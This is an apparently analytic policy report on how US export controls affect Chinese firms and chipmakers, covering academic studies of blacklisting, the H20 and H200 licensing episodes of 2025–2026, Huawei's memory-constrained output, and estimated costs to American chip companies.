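Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, used company accounts from 2012 to 2024 to compare blacklisted firms with similar ones. Over the five years after listing, blacklisted firms averaged 58% less revenue, 33% fewer employees and 36% fewer assets than the comparison firms. The revenue loss grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth, though only firms blacklisted before 2020 had five years of data. Solvency did not change, so the firms appear to have shrunk without going bankrupt.

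That last result is less informative than it sounds. Albertson and colleagues could use only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese entries they found, and they required at least three years of accounts after listing, which excluded any firm that closed quickly. They also could not see whether owners had moved business into a new company that was not on the list, which would make the business look smaller than it was. The average blacklisted firm in the sample had about 640 employees, so the results describe mid-sized manufacturers better than they describe Huawei. *Export control and earnings management* also finds that sanctioned Chinese firms manipulate their reported earnings more, though revenue and headcount are probably harder to manipulate than profit.

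These findings do not directly contradict Liu and colleagues, because Albertson and colleagues did not measure R&D or patents, and a firm can lose half its revenue and still do more research. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, measured R&D among companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges and found no significant change. They suggest that several earlier studies found an increase because they divided R&D by total assets, which Hayakawa and Yang found fell about 6%. If a firm spends 5 million yuan on R&D and its assets fall from 100 million to 94 million, its ratio of R&D to assets rises from 5% to 5.3% even though its research spending has not changed. In a second test, however, the fall in assets was not significant.

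Huawei is the usual example of a company that spent more on research after the United States blacklisted it. Its R&D spending grew 23%, from 131.6 billion yuan in 2019, the year of the listing, to 161.5 billion in 2022. But it had grown 70% between 2015 and 2018, before the listing. Huawei kept raising its research budget while its sales suffered, but the figures do not show that blacklisting accelerated its research.

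Other studies of companies listed in China reach different conclusions. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) found that blacklisting raised both R&D and patent applications between 2017 and 2022. *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation* (Yu, Wang and Zhang), which covers 2010 to 2017, found that it reduced innovation in the short term, partly because firms had to import lower-quality goods.

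*Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025) finds that manufacturers applied for about 28% more invention patents after they were blacklisted, but the share of their applications that the Chinese patent office granted within 18 months fell by almost four percentage points, from an average of about 9%. At those rates, a firm that used to file 100 applications and have 9 granted within 18 months would now file 128 and have about 7 granted in that time.

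| Study | Restriction | Years | Research and patents | Size of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule on products | 2000–2013 | R&D up 49%, patents up 41% | Sales down 3% |
| Yu and colleagues | Entity List | 2010–2017 | Innovation down in the short term | Not the focus |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | Firms added 2013–2019 | Patents down 10% | Not the focus |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List | 2015–2022 | R&D unchanged | Assets down 6% |
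| *Trading Quality for Quantity?* | Entity List | 2015–2023 | Patents up 28%, fewer granted quickly | Not the focus |
| Zhang and colleagues | Entity List | 2017–2022 | R&D and patents up | Not the focus |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List | 2012–2024 | Not measured | Revenue down 58% |

### What patents measure

Some of the disagreement comes from using patents to measure innovation. CSIS's *Are Patents Indicative of Chinese Innovation?* reports that China's national patent strategy for 2011 to 2020 called for filing incentives, and that many patents covered small design changes. Boeing, Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation*, found that Chinese patents have become narrower and less innovative over time. China IPR's *Using and Misusing Chinese Patent Data* (2026) accepts that China has become a major innovative economy, but notes that patent numbers also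 reflect government incentives and companies' export plans. IPWatchdog's *Stop Telling Yourself China’s Patent Boom Doesn’t Matter* (2026) concedes that critics of Chinese patents were once largely right, but argues that their view is getting harder to defend.

Raw patent counts are the weakest evidence that restriction speeds up innovation. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese applications for semiconductor patents rose 42% in a year, to 46,591, while American ones rose 9%. Mathys & Squire, the firm that published the figures, attributed the Chinese increase to American export restrictions. To support that claim, the firm would have to compare Chinese chip patents with Chinese patents in fields the US had not restricted.

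Patent quality is also hard to measure. Citations take years to accumulate, so they are a poor guide to the quality of recent patents. The speed of a grant can be measured sooner, and firms that want the rights to an invention have more reason to seek a quick grant than firms that file to collect a subsidy. But the patent office also gives priority to industries that Beijing favours. The decline that *Trading Quality for Quantity?* reports was concentrated outside those industries, so part of it may reflect the office's priorities.

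Researchers can instead look at patents that Chinese firms also file abroad, but these are only about 1% of the total, and firms file abroad mainly where they hope to sell. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) suggests that American restrictions reduced Chinese firms' overseas filings by shrinking their American market. A blacklisted firm that has lost foreign customers may therefore file fewer foreign patents even if its engineers invent as much as before.

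### Other reasons the results differ

The 2007 rule cut firms off from only certain products, whereas blacklisting cuts one firm off from nearly everything American and can frighten away its customers and research partners. Blacklisting therefore probably does that firm more harm. It also helps Chinese suppliers less, because they gain only the blacklisted firm's orders while its rivals keep buying American goods. A limit on AI chips restricts a product for a whole country, as the 2007 rule did for military uses, so Liu and colleagues' results are more relevant in that respect, although they are also the oldest.

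The researchers also disagree about which firms count as blacklisted. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* counts fourteen publicly traded companies because their parent, the state aircraft maker AVIC, is on the list. Hayakawa and Yang also treat whole corporate groups as blacklisted, although they note that the licence requirement did not automatically extend to separate subsidiaries. Some of these firms may have lost little, which could help explain why Hayakawa and Yang found a 6% fall in assets where Albertson and colleagues found 36%. The two studies also cover different periods, since Hayakawa and Yang's main estimate is for the first year only.

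Restrictions also affect buyers and makers differently. In the AI industry, the buyers are companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the makers are Huawei and the factories that supply it. Estimating g, the loss of future Chinese output when an American firm sells a chip, requires knowing how the makers respond. Most of the studies follow firms that were cut off from a product, whether or not they could make it themselves. The evidence on makers is mainly the small number of supplier patents that Liu and colleagues found and the modest increase that Cao and colleagues found in upstream fields. By contrast, Yu and colleagues found that blacklisting held back upstream firms more than others.

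Tariffs make the effect of export restrictions harder to isolate from 2018 onwards, because Washington raised tariffs and expanded the Entity List in the same years, often against the same kinds of company. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation*, found that firms more exposed to American tariffs filed fewer patents. Hayakawa and Yang compared firms within the same industry and year, which removes the average effect of tariffs on each industry, but tariffs can still affect exporters differently from firms in the same industry that sell only in China.

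Subsidies are harder to account for. Hayakawa and Yang found that blacklisted firms received about 23% more in government subsidies, mostly in the year of listing. If Beijing paid because of the American restriction, the subsidy is part of the restriction's effect, and excluding it would understate the backfire. If Beijing would have paid anyway, including it would overstate the backfire. Both are partly true of chips. China had already announced its national semiconductor policy in 2014, eight years before the chip controls. A similar problem arises in Russia, where one study reviewed by Albertson and colleagues found that sanctioned firms' revenue rose. Other researchers attribute the rise to government subsidies, contracts and loans.

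China's dependence on foreign knowledge has also changed since 2007. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) matched scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents to earlier papers that used them. The share of matches to papers from China rose from 1% in 2000 to 26% in 2025, while the share to papers from the United States fell from 32% to 17%. China overtook the United States in 2021. Semiconductors and AI followed the same pattern, although the American share was still slightly larger in high-performance computing. China's share partly reflects the number of papers it publishes, since a phrase can appear in a Chinese paper that had no influence on the inventor. But Chen and Esposito also traced phrases less than ten years old to the country that first used them, and 46% of those in Chinese patents came from China and 12% from the United States.

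If Chinese firms rely less on American science, losing American partners should hurt them less than it hurt the firms Cao and colleagues studied, and they should be better able to develop substitutes than firms were in 2007. Both changes make restrictions more likely to backfire. However, Chen and Esposito measure access to ideas, and a company with full access to research on advanced chips still needs machines that can make them.

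### Why none of these results applies directly to AI chips

All of these studies estimate the effect of having a restriction at all, but officials deciding on one more step need to know the effect of that step. Commentators often apply the studies directly to today's policy. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, cited a study of controls on dual-use technology from 2007 to 2019 as a sign that the American crackdown on advanced chips is "boomeranging".

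Liu and colleagues' main result is that R&D rose 49% when American supplies of the controlled goods fell by about 90%. If research responds in proportion, a restriction a tenth as severe might raise R&D by about 5%. If firms respond mainly to the fear of losing their suppliers, even a mild restriction could produce most of the 49% increase, and tightening it later would add little. If a Chinese supplier needs a large market to recover the cost of designing a substitute, a mild restriction might produce no extra research at all. The 2007 data fit all of these possibilities because BIS imposed only one level of restriction.

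Hayakawa and Yang came closest to testing different levels of restriction. They separated firms whose licence applications get case-by-case review from firms that face a presumption of denial. Firms under the looser policy built up inventories, and firms under the stricter one received more subsidies, but R&D did not change significantly in either group. This is weak evidence about the effect of strictness, because BIS probably applies the presumption of denial to the firms that worry it most, and those firms may differ in other ways.

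The chip controls also lack a good comparison group, since the October 2022 rule applied to every AI company in China at once. Jin and colleagues instead compared how often developers copied language-model projects and other projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, around the dates of the rules. This can show whether interest in open AI software changed within weeks of a rule. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rule, and DeepSeek released R1 less than two months after the December 2024 rule, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the controls from excitement over new models. Copying software is also weak evidence of progress in making chips.

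The largest difference from 2007 is that Washington now also restricts what Chinese firms need to make substitutes. A Chinese manufacturer replacing an American component in 2008 could probably buy most of the foreign machines and materials it needed. Replacing an Nvidia chip requires advanced chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, and the United States restricts China's access to both.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese factories can make processors for 1 million AI chips a year but can obtain enough memory for only 600,000. Research could make each chip better, but only more memory would raise the number of chips, even if factories learned to make 50% more processors. A ban on Nvidia chips could therefore cause a surge in patents, R&D and orders for Chinese chip designers while hardly changing China's computing power for several years. Chinese buyers' move to domestic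 chips since 2022 fits this account, because CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds it most visible among older and simpler chips. China can make those without the most advanced machines, and had been expanding its capacity since at least 2014.

Tool and memory controls can backfire too. Controls on foreign machines give Chinese toolmakers orders they would otherwise struggle to win from Chinese factories, and a chance to learn from those factories' engineers. The increases among suppliers in Liu and colleagues' study and among upstream fields in Cao and colleagues' study are small, but they point to this effect and so count somewhat against Ben Thompson's proposal to restrict machines instead of chips. Machine controls probably hold Chinese suppliers back at first, but how long the delay lasts depends on how quickly Chinese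 firms can build their own machines.

None of the studies measures backfire in chips, or in months of delay. Liu and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether the extra patents led to lasting technological upgrading or large productivity gains. So no empirical estimate supports the five-year example in which sales set the target's chip industry back by a year. Replacing that assumption with 2007 evidence would require guessing how much R&D turns into patents, how many patents turn into working products, and how many of those products the available tools can manufacture.

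An analyst can still keep g and displacement, d, consistent, because both depend on whether Chinese chipmakers have unsold chips. If they sell everything they can make, d is low and an imported chip takes little research money from them. Someone who opposes selling chips to China because it cannot meet its own demand can therefore reasonably assume a small g, and anyone who thinks sales would hold back Huawei should also accept that they add less to China's computing power. The link between g and d could fail if investors look ahead, because a Chinese chipmaker that sells out this year may still build fewer factories if it expects Nvidia to return next year.

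## Test the estimates against the H20 and H200 decisions

In 2025 and 2026 the US government banned exports of Nvidia's H20 to China and then allowed them again, blocked the B30A, and approved the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. These decisions are the closest thing to an experiment with the export limit, and they produced figures that the patent studies lack for chips licensed, shipped and sold.

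### What the two sides predicted

The Trump administration expected sales to hold Chinese chipmakers back. David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, led a group of officials who argued that shipping strong chips to China would discourage Huawei from trying even harder to catch up with Nvidia, according to Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*. Trump said the sales would cut demand for chips from Huawei and from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer. Sacks and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, also argued that Chinese companies would build their AI systems on American software and come to depend on it. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, called the hope of lasting dependence "a delusion".

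The Institute for Progress predicted that H200 sales would add to China's computing power and do little to slow its chip industry. Huawei could not make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so H200 purchases would not reduce its sales. Beijing would also sustain demand for domestic chips through procurement rules, whatever Washington did. The Congressional Research Service similarly notes that China already sought self-reliance and restricted foreign firms' access to its market as Chinese firms became more capable.

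Selling American chips to China can hold back Chinese chipmakers only if Beijing lets companies buy them, if those companies would otherwise have bought Chinese chips, and if Chinese chipmakers invest less when they sell less. The Institute for Progress disputed the last two conditions but assumed the first. It noted that Beijing had restricted the H20 but not the H200, which had no Chinese competitor, and expected Chinese companies to buy significant volumes. McGuire (2025), in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, called Beijing's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Critics and supporters of the sales therefore both expected China to buy.

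### The H20

Nvidia sold about 1 million H20s in China in 2024, and Huawei sold 200,000 of its competing Ascend 910B, according to MERICS's *Despite Huawei’s progress, Nvidia continues to dominate AI chips market in China*. Huawei planned to make 300,000 of the 910B in 2025 and 100,000 of the newer 910C.

Washington halted H20 sales in April 2025, announced in July that they could resume, and in August approved them in return for 15% of the proceeds. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House panel on China, protested the July decision. He argued that the H20 should be compared with the best chip China could make in volume, which it easily outperformed, especially in memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (2025).

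Beijing then moved to stop the sales that Moolenaar had wanted Washington to block. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies were told to stop ordering Nvidia's chips after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke in an interview of getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology. China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied. By December, Beijing had barred state-funded data centres and technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025).

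Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. That is about twice the 400,000 Huawei had planned, which gives some support to the view that bans speed up Chinese chipmaking. But many of these chips were only partly Chinese. Epoch AI (2026) cites a teardown of the 910C that found processors made by TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both and used up much of the stock in 2025, so part of the increase came from parts it can't use again.

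### The B30A and the H200

In November 2025 Trump refused to let Nvidia sell the B30A to China, saying that nobody outside the United States would get the most advanced chips. A month later he approved the H200. The two chips were closer in value to buyers than those decisions suggest. The Institute for Progress estimated that a Chinese company building a supercomputer for training would pay about 20% more than an American company if it used B30As and about 50% more if it used H200s. On that estimate, approving the H200 instead of the B30A raised the Chinese company's costs by about a quarter. For running models for users, the H200 may have been the better chip, since McGuire calculates that it reads memory 20% faster.

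ByteDance and Alibaba asked Nvidia about large H200 orders within days, and people in the industry told Reuters that no Chinese chip matched the H200 for training. Nvidia planned to send 40,000 to 80,000 chips from existing stock by mid-February, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), and expected orders for more than 1 million.

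The obstacle to H200 sales was the Chinese government. In the same week in January that BIS published its new rule, Chinese customs officials were reported to be blocking H200 shipments, and makers of circuit boards and other parts paused production, according to Report.az's *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments* (2026). Beijing then authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 H200s, but the companies did not place orders, according to Wang and Delach in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*. The US government was also divided, and in early February the State Department held up licences while it pressed for tighter conditions.

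### Licences and deliveries

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released normally confidential licensing records. Nvidia and AMD had asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs, AMD's equivalent, between December and May. By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) gives the total as 879,000.

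BIS had approved about a quarter of the chips requested. It may have refused the other 2.5 million, or it may still have been considering them. CNAS had estimated that the January rule's cap would allow almost 900,000 H200s, so the cap may have determined how many chips BIS approved, although the approved total also includes AMD's chips.

Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have ties to the Chinese military, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. McGuire called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, also said that two companies named in Nvidia's applications were fronts for smugglers. Being on the Pentagon's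 list does not prove that a company's chips would serve the military. But an official who only wanted to keep American chips from the Chinese military would need confidence in BIS's screening, and these records weaken that confidence.

Few of the approved chips had reached Chinese companies by November. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as Shepardson and Freifeld report. By early November about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

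Nvidia's accounts give a rough check on these reports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to Chinese customers in the three months to 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). In late 2025 a server with eight H200s cost about $300,000 in China's unofficial market, or $37,500 per chip. At that price $2.4 billion buys 64,000 chips, which fits deliveries of 10,000 each to half a dozen companies. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have cost more than $20 billion, so either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those sales or the reported number is too high.

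On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. It gave no reason. Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive five days earlier.

### When Beijing's limit is the tighter one

The number of H200s that Chinese companies can legally import is the smallest of what Washington allows (A), what Beijing allows (B), and what the companies want to buy (D).

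imports = min(A, B, D)

Economists call the smallest of these the binding limit, because only changing that limit changes the result. The 2026 figures show which limit was binding.

| Amount | Number of chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to ship | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Orders Nvidia expected | More than 1 million | January 2026 |
| BIS approved | 879,868 | By 11 May 2026 |
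| Beijing authorised for three companies | 400,000 | Early 2026 |
| Total Beijing was reportedly willing to approve | Fewer than 200,000 | July 2026 |

Suppose the American limit (A) is 880,000 chips, Beijing's limit (B) is 200,000 and Chinese demand (D) is 1 million. China legally imports 200,000 chips, and would still do so if Washington raised its limit to 2 million or cut it to 300,000. Legal imports would fall only if Washington cut its limit below 200,000. In 2024, when Beijing let companies buy freely, the American limit on chip performance did constrain China, and loosening it would have given China more computing power.

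Approving sales can still have effects when Beijing's limit is the binding one. Making the H200s in Hong Kong took capacity that Nvidia could have used for Blackwells. They amount to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.6% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. Some of them may also leak into the mainland, where buyers have turned to intermediaries who have brought in small quantities by indirect routes. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server there cost about $900,000, three times the price a year earlier.

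That price suggests that Beijing's limit is holding Chinese companies back. They probably wouldn't pay three times as much for an H200 if they could get an equally good Huawei chip. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a total list price of more than $35 billion. Beijing requires companies to seek approval for these imports too, so orders that large may also stall.

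### Why Beijing refused

Wang and Delach, student analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected arguments that Chinese state media and commentators close to the government made for and against buying H200s.

Writers in favour said that China has engineers and ideas but too little computing power, so its companies train models slowly and cannot serve as many users as they want. In July 2025 an interview in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, acknowledged that the Nvidia chips China could then buy were inadequate for training trillion-parameter models.

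Writers who opposed buying the H200 argued that Washington could withdraw it without warning, as it had done with the H20 after Chinese companies built systems around that chip. *Economic Daily*, another state newspaper, said that a temporary loosening could not repair the lost trust. Other writers feared that the chips might contain hidden surveillance or shutdown features, or that companies would write so much software for CUDA that moving to Huawei's platform would become too expensive. State media also argued that Chinese chipmakers needed customers and user feedback at that moment, and that Nvidia would take both.

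Chinese writers who made this last argument agreed with Sacks that American chips would deprive Huawei of customers. But if Beijing believes that, it has a good reason to keep the chips out, and American officials gave it more reason each time they explained the strategy in public. The strategy can work only if Beijing either disagrees with that prediction or needs computing power so badly that it accepts the damage to its own chipmakers.

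Beijing has tried to get the H200's computing power without hurting Chinese chipmakers. Officials considered making companies buy a set number of Chinese chips with each H200. *The Information*, a technology publication, reported in July that officials had told companies they could get H200s for training but should favour Chinese chips for inference, where Chinese chips come closer to Nvidia's. If Beijing admits foreign chips only for work that Chinese chips do badly, they will displace few sales of Chinese chips, as the Institute for Progress predicted.

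State newspapers show which arguments the authorities are willing to publish, but they are weaker evidence of how officials weighed them. McGuire may also be right that Beijing refused the H20 to get the H200, and the H200 to get Blackwells. But that tactic would have been expensive, because Beijing has now turned down most of the H200s on offer for a year while Chinese companies paid triple for them on the unofficial market.

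### What Chinese chipmakers produced

Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to reach about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Demand grew after DeepSeek released V4, which it had adapted to Huawei's chips, and the price of Huawei's Ascend 950PR rose about 20%. Huawei aimed to make 750,000 950PR chips in 2026, fewer than customers wanted.

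Its production depends on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which makes Huawei's processors without the most advanced lithography machines. SMIC gets substantially fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does. The share that work, called the yield, falls quickly as chips get larger, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. For example, with 0.2 randomly placed defects per square centimetre (an invented figure), about 26% of 665-square-millimetre chips would have no defects, compared with 45% of 400-square-millimetre chips. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei shrank each of the two processors in its chip from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres when it moved from the 910C to the 950. The smaller processors are cheaper to make, but the 950 calculates only about half as fast as an H100.

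Memory is a tighter constraint than processors. In September 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's capacity would stop being the bottleneck by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimated how many chips Huawei could make in 2026 from each supply of memory.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese, in place of HBM |
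| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Newly smuggled HBM |

Chinese HBM therefore supports only 16% of the 1.5 million chips. All 1.5 million together provide about 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's output for the year, and no more than 6% at the top of Epoch's uncertainty range. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign HBM in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In December 2025, McGuire similarly estimated Huawei's 2026 output at under 3% of Nvidia's in the median case, and about 4% if Huawei made twice as many chips.

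Comparing Huawei's output with the approved exports is a better guide than these shares to how much an American sale would matter to China, because Nvidia sells to the whole world. If all 879,868 chips had arrived, they would have added roughly 880,000 H100-equivalents, as much as Huawei made that year. By keeping most of them out, Beijing gave up computing power equal to about a year of Huawei's production.

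A memory shortage also weakens the argument that sales reduce China's incentive to build its own chips, at least for 2026, because Huawei can sell every chip it can find memory for. Imported H200s may still lower the price Huawei can charge, and so the money it has for research. But according to Wang and Delach, Beijing is putting as much as $70 billion into supporting its chipmakers, nearly six times Huawei's expected AI chip revenue. Huawei's investment therefore probably depends less on sales than an American company's would. The argument could become stronger later in the decade, because Huawei would have more chips to sell if it had more memory. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028.

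Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from more than 300,000 to 572,000, according to IDC figures reported in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan, 2026). IDC's growth rates imply that Nvidia lost about 530,000 sales and all other suppliers together gained about 640,000. At first glance, these figures might suggest that Chinese chips replaced every missing Nvidia chip.

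But Chinese chipmakers were expanding before Nvidia lost those sales, and IDC counted chips without adjusting for what they can do. If most of the lost sales were H20s, the replacements calculate faster but often read memory more slowly. The 950PR's memory runs at less than half the speed of the H20's. Growth also slowed when a continued shortage of Nvidia chips should have sped it up. Huawei shipped at most about 510,000 chips in the second half of 2025, as much as 70% more than in the first half. Its shipments then grew only about 12% in the first half of 2026.

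### Bernstein's two forecasts

Bernstein, a research and brokerage firm, forecast China's 2026 AI chip market with and without H200 sales. Li's *Huawei matches Nvidia in China's AI chip market*, in the Taiwanese technology publication DIGITIMES, covered its estimates, and ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов* relayed the figures. Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% of a $20.4 billion market in 2025. Without H200 sales, Nvidia would fall to 8% in 2026 and Huawei would rise to 55 to 60%. With them, Nvidia would hold 30 to 35% and Huawei 45 to 48%.

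Taking the middle of each range, Huawei's share is about 11 percentage points lower with H200 sales. This doesn't show that the sales would slow Huawei down, because a company's share can fall while its sales stay the same or grow, if the market grows. To work out how much H200 sales would displace other companies' sales, set the whole market without H200 sales at 100, so that Nvidia sells 8 and everyone else sells 92. With H200 sales, Nvidia's share is 32.5%, and the amount of displacement depends on how large the market becomes.

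| Case | Nvidia's sales | Everyone else's sales | Whole market | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No H200 sales | 8 | 92 | 100 | |
| H200 sales, market the same size | 32.5 | 67.5 | 100 | 1 |
| H200 sales, market 18.5% larger | 38.5 | 80 | 118.5 | 0.4 |
| H200 sales, market 36% larger | 44 | 92 | 136 | 0 |

In the third row, Nvidia gains 30.5 and the other companies lose 12, which is a displacement of about 0.4 in money terms. Bernstein's shares fit every row, so they are compatible both with Sacks's view that each dollar spent on Nvidia is a dollar lost to Chinese chipmakers and with the Institute for Progress's view that Chinese chipmakers lose nothing. The shortages of 2026 suggest that the lower rows are closer to the truth, because companies that cannot buy enough chips would probably spend more if more were for sale.

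Other figures do not clear this up. If Huawei's expected $12 billion is 55 to 60% of the market, the market is worth only $20 billion to $22 billion, hardly more than in 2025, though Bernstein expected growth of about 50% a year. An Associated Press story from June 2026, which ran in Portuguese in Folha de Pernambuco's *China* (2026), repeated Bernstein's 8% for Nvidia but put Huawei at about 50%. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, had expected Chinese chips to take about 50% of the high-end market in 2026 and imports such as the H200 nearly 30%, according to I-Connect007. In August, after the H200s had failed to arrive, TrendForce (2026) raised its forecast for the Chinese share to nearly 90%. These figures are also shares, so they have the same weakness.

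The published shares for 2026 are also far apart. IDC estimated that Nvidia supplied 34% of chips shipped in the first half, while Huang had said that Nvidia's market share was zero. Eric Xu, a Huawei leader, said in September that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, though the company acknowledged that Nvidia's share was hard to establish, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted or whether they included smuggled chips. A cheap graphics card would count as much as an H200 in IDC's share of units but much less in Bernstein's share of spending. An official could therefore support very different views of how well Huawei was doing by choosing different sources.

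### Why the test is not clean

Nobody can separate the effects of the American H20 and H200 decisions from the effects of the Chinese actions that accompanied them. Washington lifted the H20 ban in July 2025, and Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia the same month. In January 2026 BIS opened the route for H200s, and Chinese customs closed it within days. The two countries' decisions were also connected, because Beijing was responding to Washington, and Washington was setting its chip policy during trade talks with Beijing.

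Earlier bans had also changed how Beijing responded to later offers. The Associated Press reported, in an account carried by ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), that Beijing had already switched to promoting domestic chips by the time Huang won permission to sell. If Washington had offered the H200 in 2024, before it banned the H20 without warning, Chinese officials might well have let companies buy it. The 2026 refusal is therefore poor evidence that the administration's plan could never have worked, and better evidence that a ban keeps affecting how the buyer behaves after it is lifted.

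Most of the chips also never arrived, so the year could not show how large sales affect Huawei. Even if they had arrived, a year would have been too short to tell. A Chinese factory that opened in 2026 would have been planned before anyone knew about the H200 decision, and if Huawei cancelled a factory because of the sales, the lost production would not show up in the figures until 2028 or later.

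Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips abroad throughout this period, which made it easier for Beijing to refuse the H200. BIS restricted those rentals on 16 November, one day before Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s. Beijing has promised countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If the new rule works, Beijing will have to choose between its chipmakers' need for customers and its AI companies' need for computing power. About 600,000 H200s are already waiting in Hong Kong.

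## Estimate the cost to the restricting country's own chip firms

In November 2026, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China and raised its sales forecast for the next financial year. American chipmakers have long warned that losing sales in China would deprive them of the money they need to stay ahead. That may still prove true for some companies, or for Nvidia in a year when it has chips it cannot sell.

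### How a lost sale could shrink the lead

Critics of the controls expect that a company that cannot sell in China will earn less and so spend less on research. A few years later, its products would be weaker than they otherwise would have been, and it would lose customers elsewhere too. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* calls the worst case a "death spiral".

The chip industry is prone to this because companies pay most of their costs before the first sale. Suppose a company spends $10 billion designing a chip and sells 5 million of them, so the design costs $2,000 per chip. If the company loses a fifth of its sales, that figure rises to $2,500, and a rival that wins those orders can spread its own design costs over more chips. In the inequality for selling one more chip, r stands for the value to the United States of avoiding this.

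### ITIF's estimate of losing the whole market

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*, published in November 2025, estimates what would happen if American chip companies lost some or all of their sales to China. China accounted for $77 billion of their $318 billion in worldwide chip sales in 2024. They spend 17.7% of their revenue on R&D, and the paper assumes that share would stay constant.

| Scenario | Chinese sales lost | First-year revenue lost | First-year R&D lost | US share of world chip sales after five years |
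|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoupling | 0% | 0 | 0 | 48% |
| Entity List only | 10% | $8 billion | $1 billion | 47% |
| Quarter decoupling | 25% | $19 billion | $3 billion | 45% |
| Half decoupling | 50% | $38 billion | $7 billion | 43% |
| Full decoupling | 100% | $77 billion | $14 billion | 38% |

No American rule has come close to the scenario in the bottom row, which ITIF calls hypothetical. The $77 billion covers every kind of chip, including sensors for cars and memory for phones. Logic chips, which include AI processors, account for $26 billion of it. Nvidia's licensed H200 sales to China in the autumn of 2026 ran at $2.4 billion a quarter, which over a year would be about an eighth of the $77 billion.

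ITIF subtracted the lost Chinese sales from total revenue, which assumes that nobody else would buy the chips. It also treated research as a fixed share of sales and called this conservative, since companies usually cut the share when revenue falls. A very profitable company could instead keep its research budget steady by accepting a lower profit.

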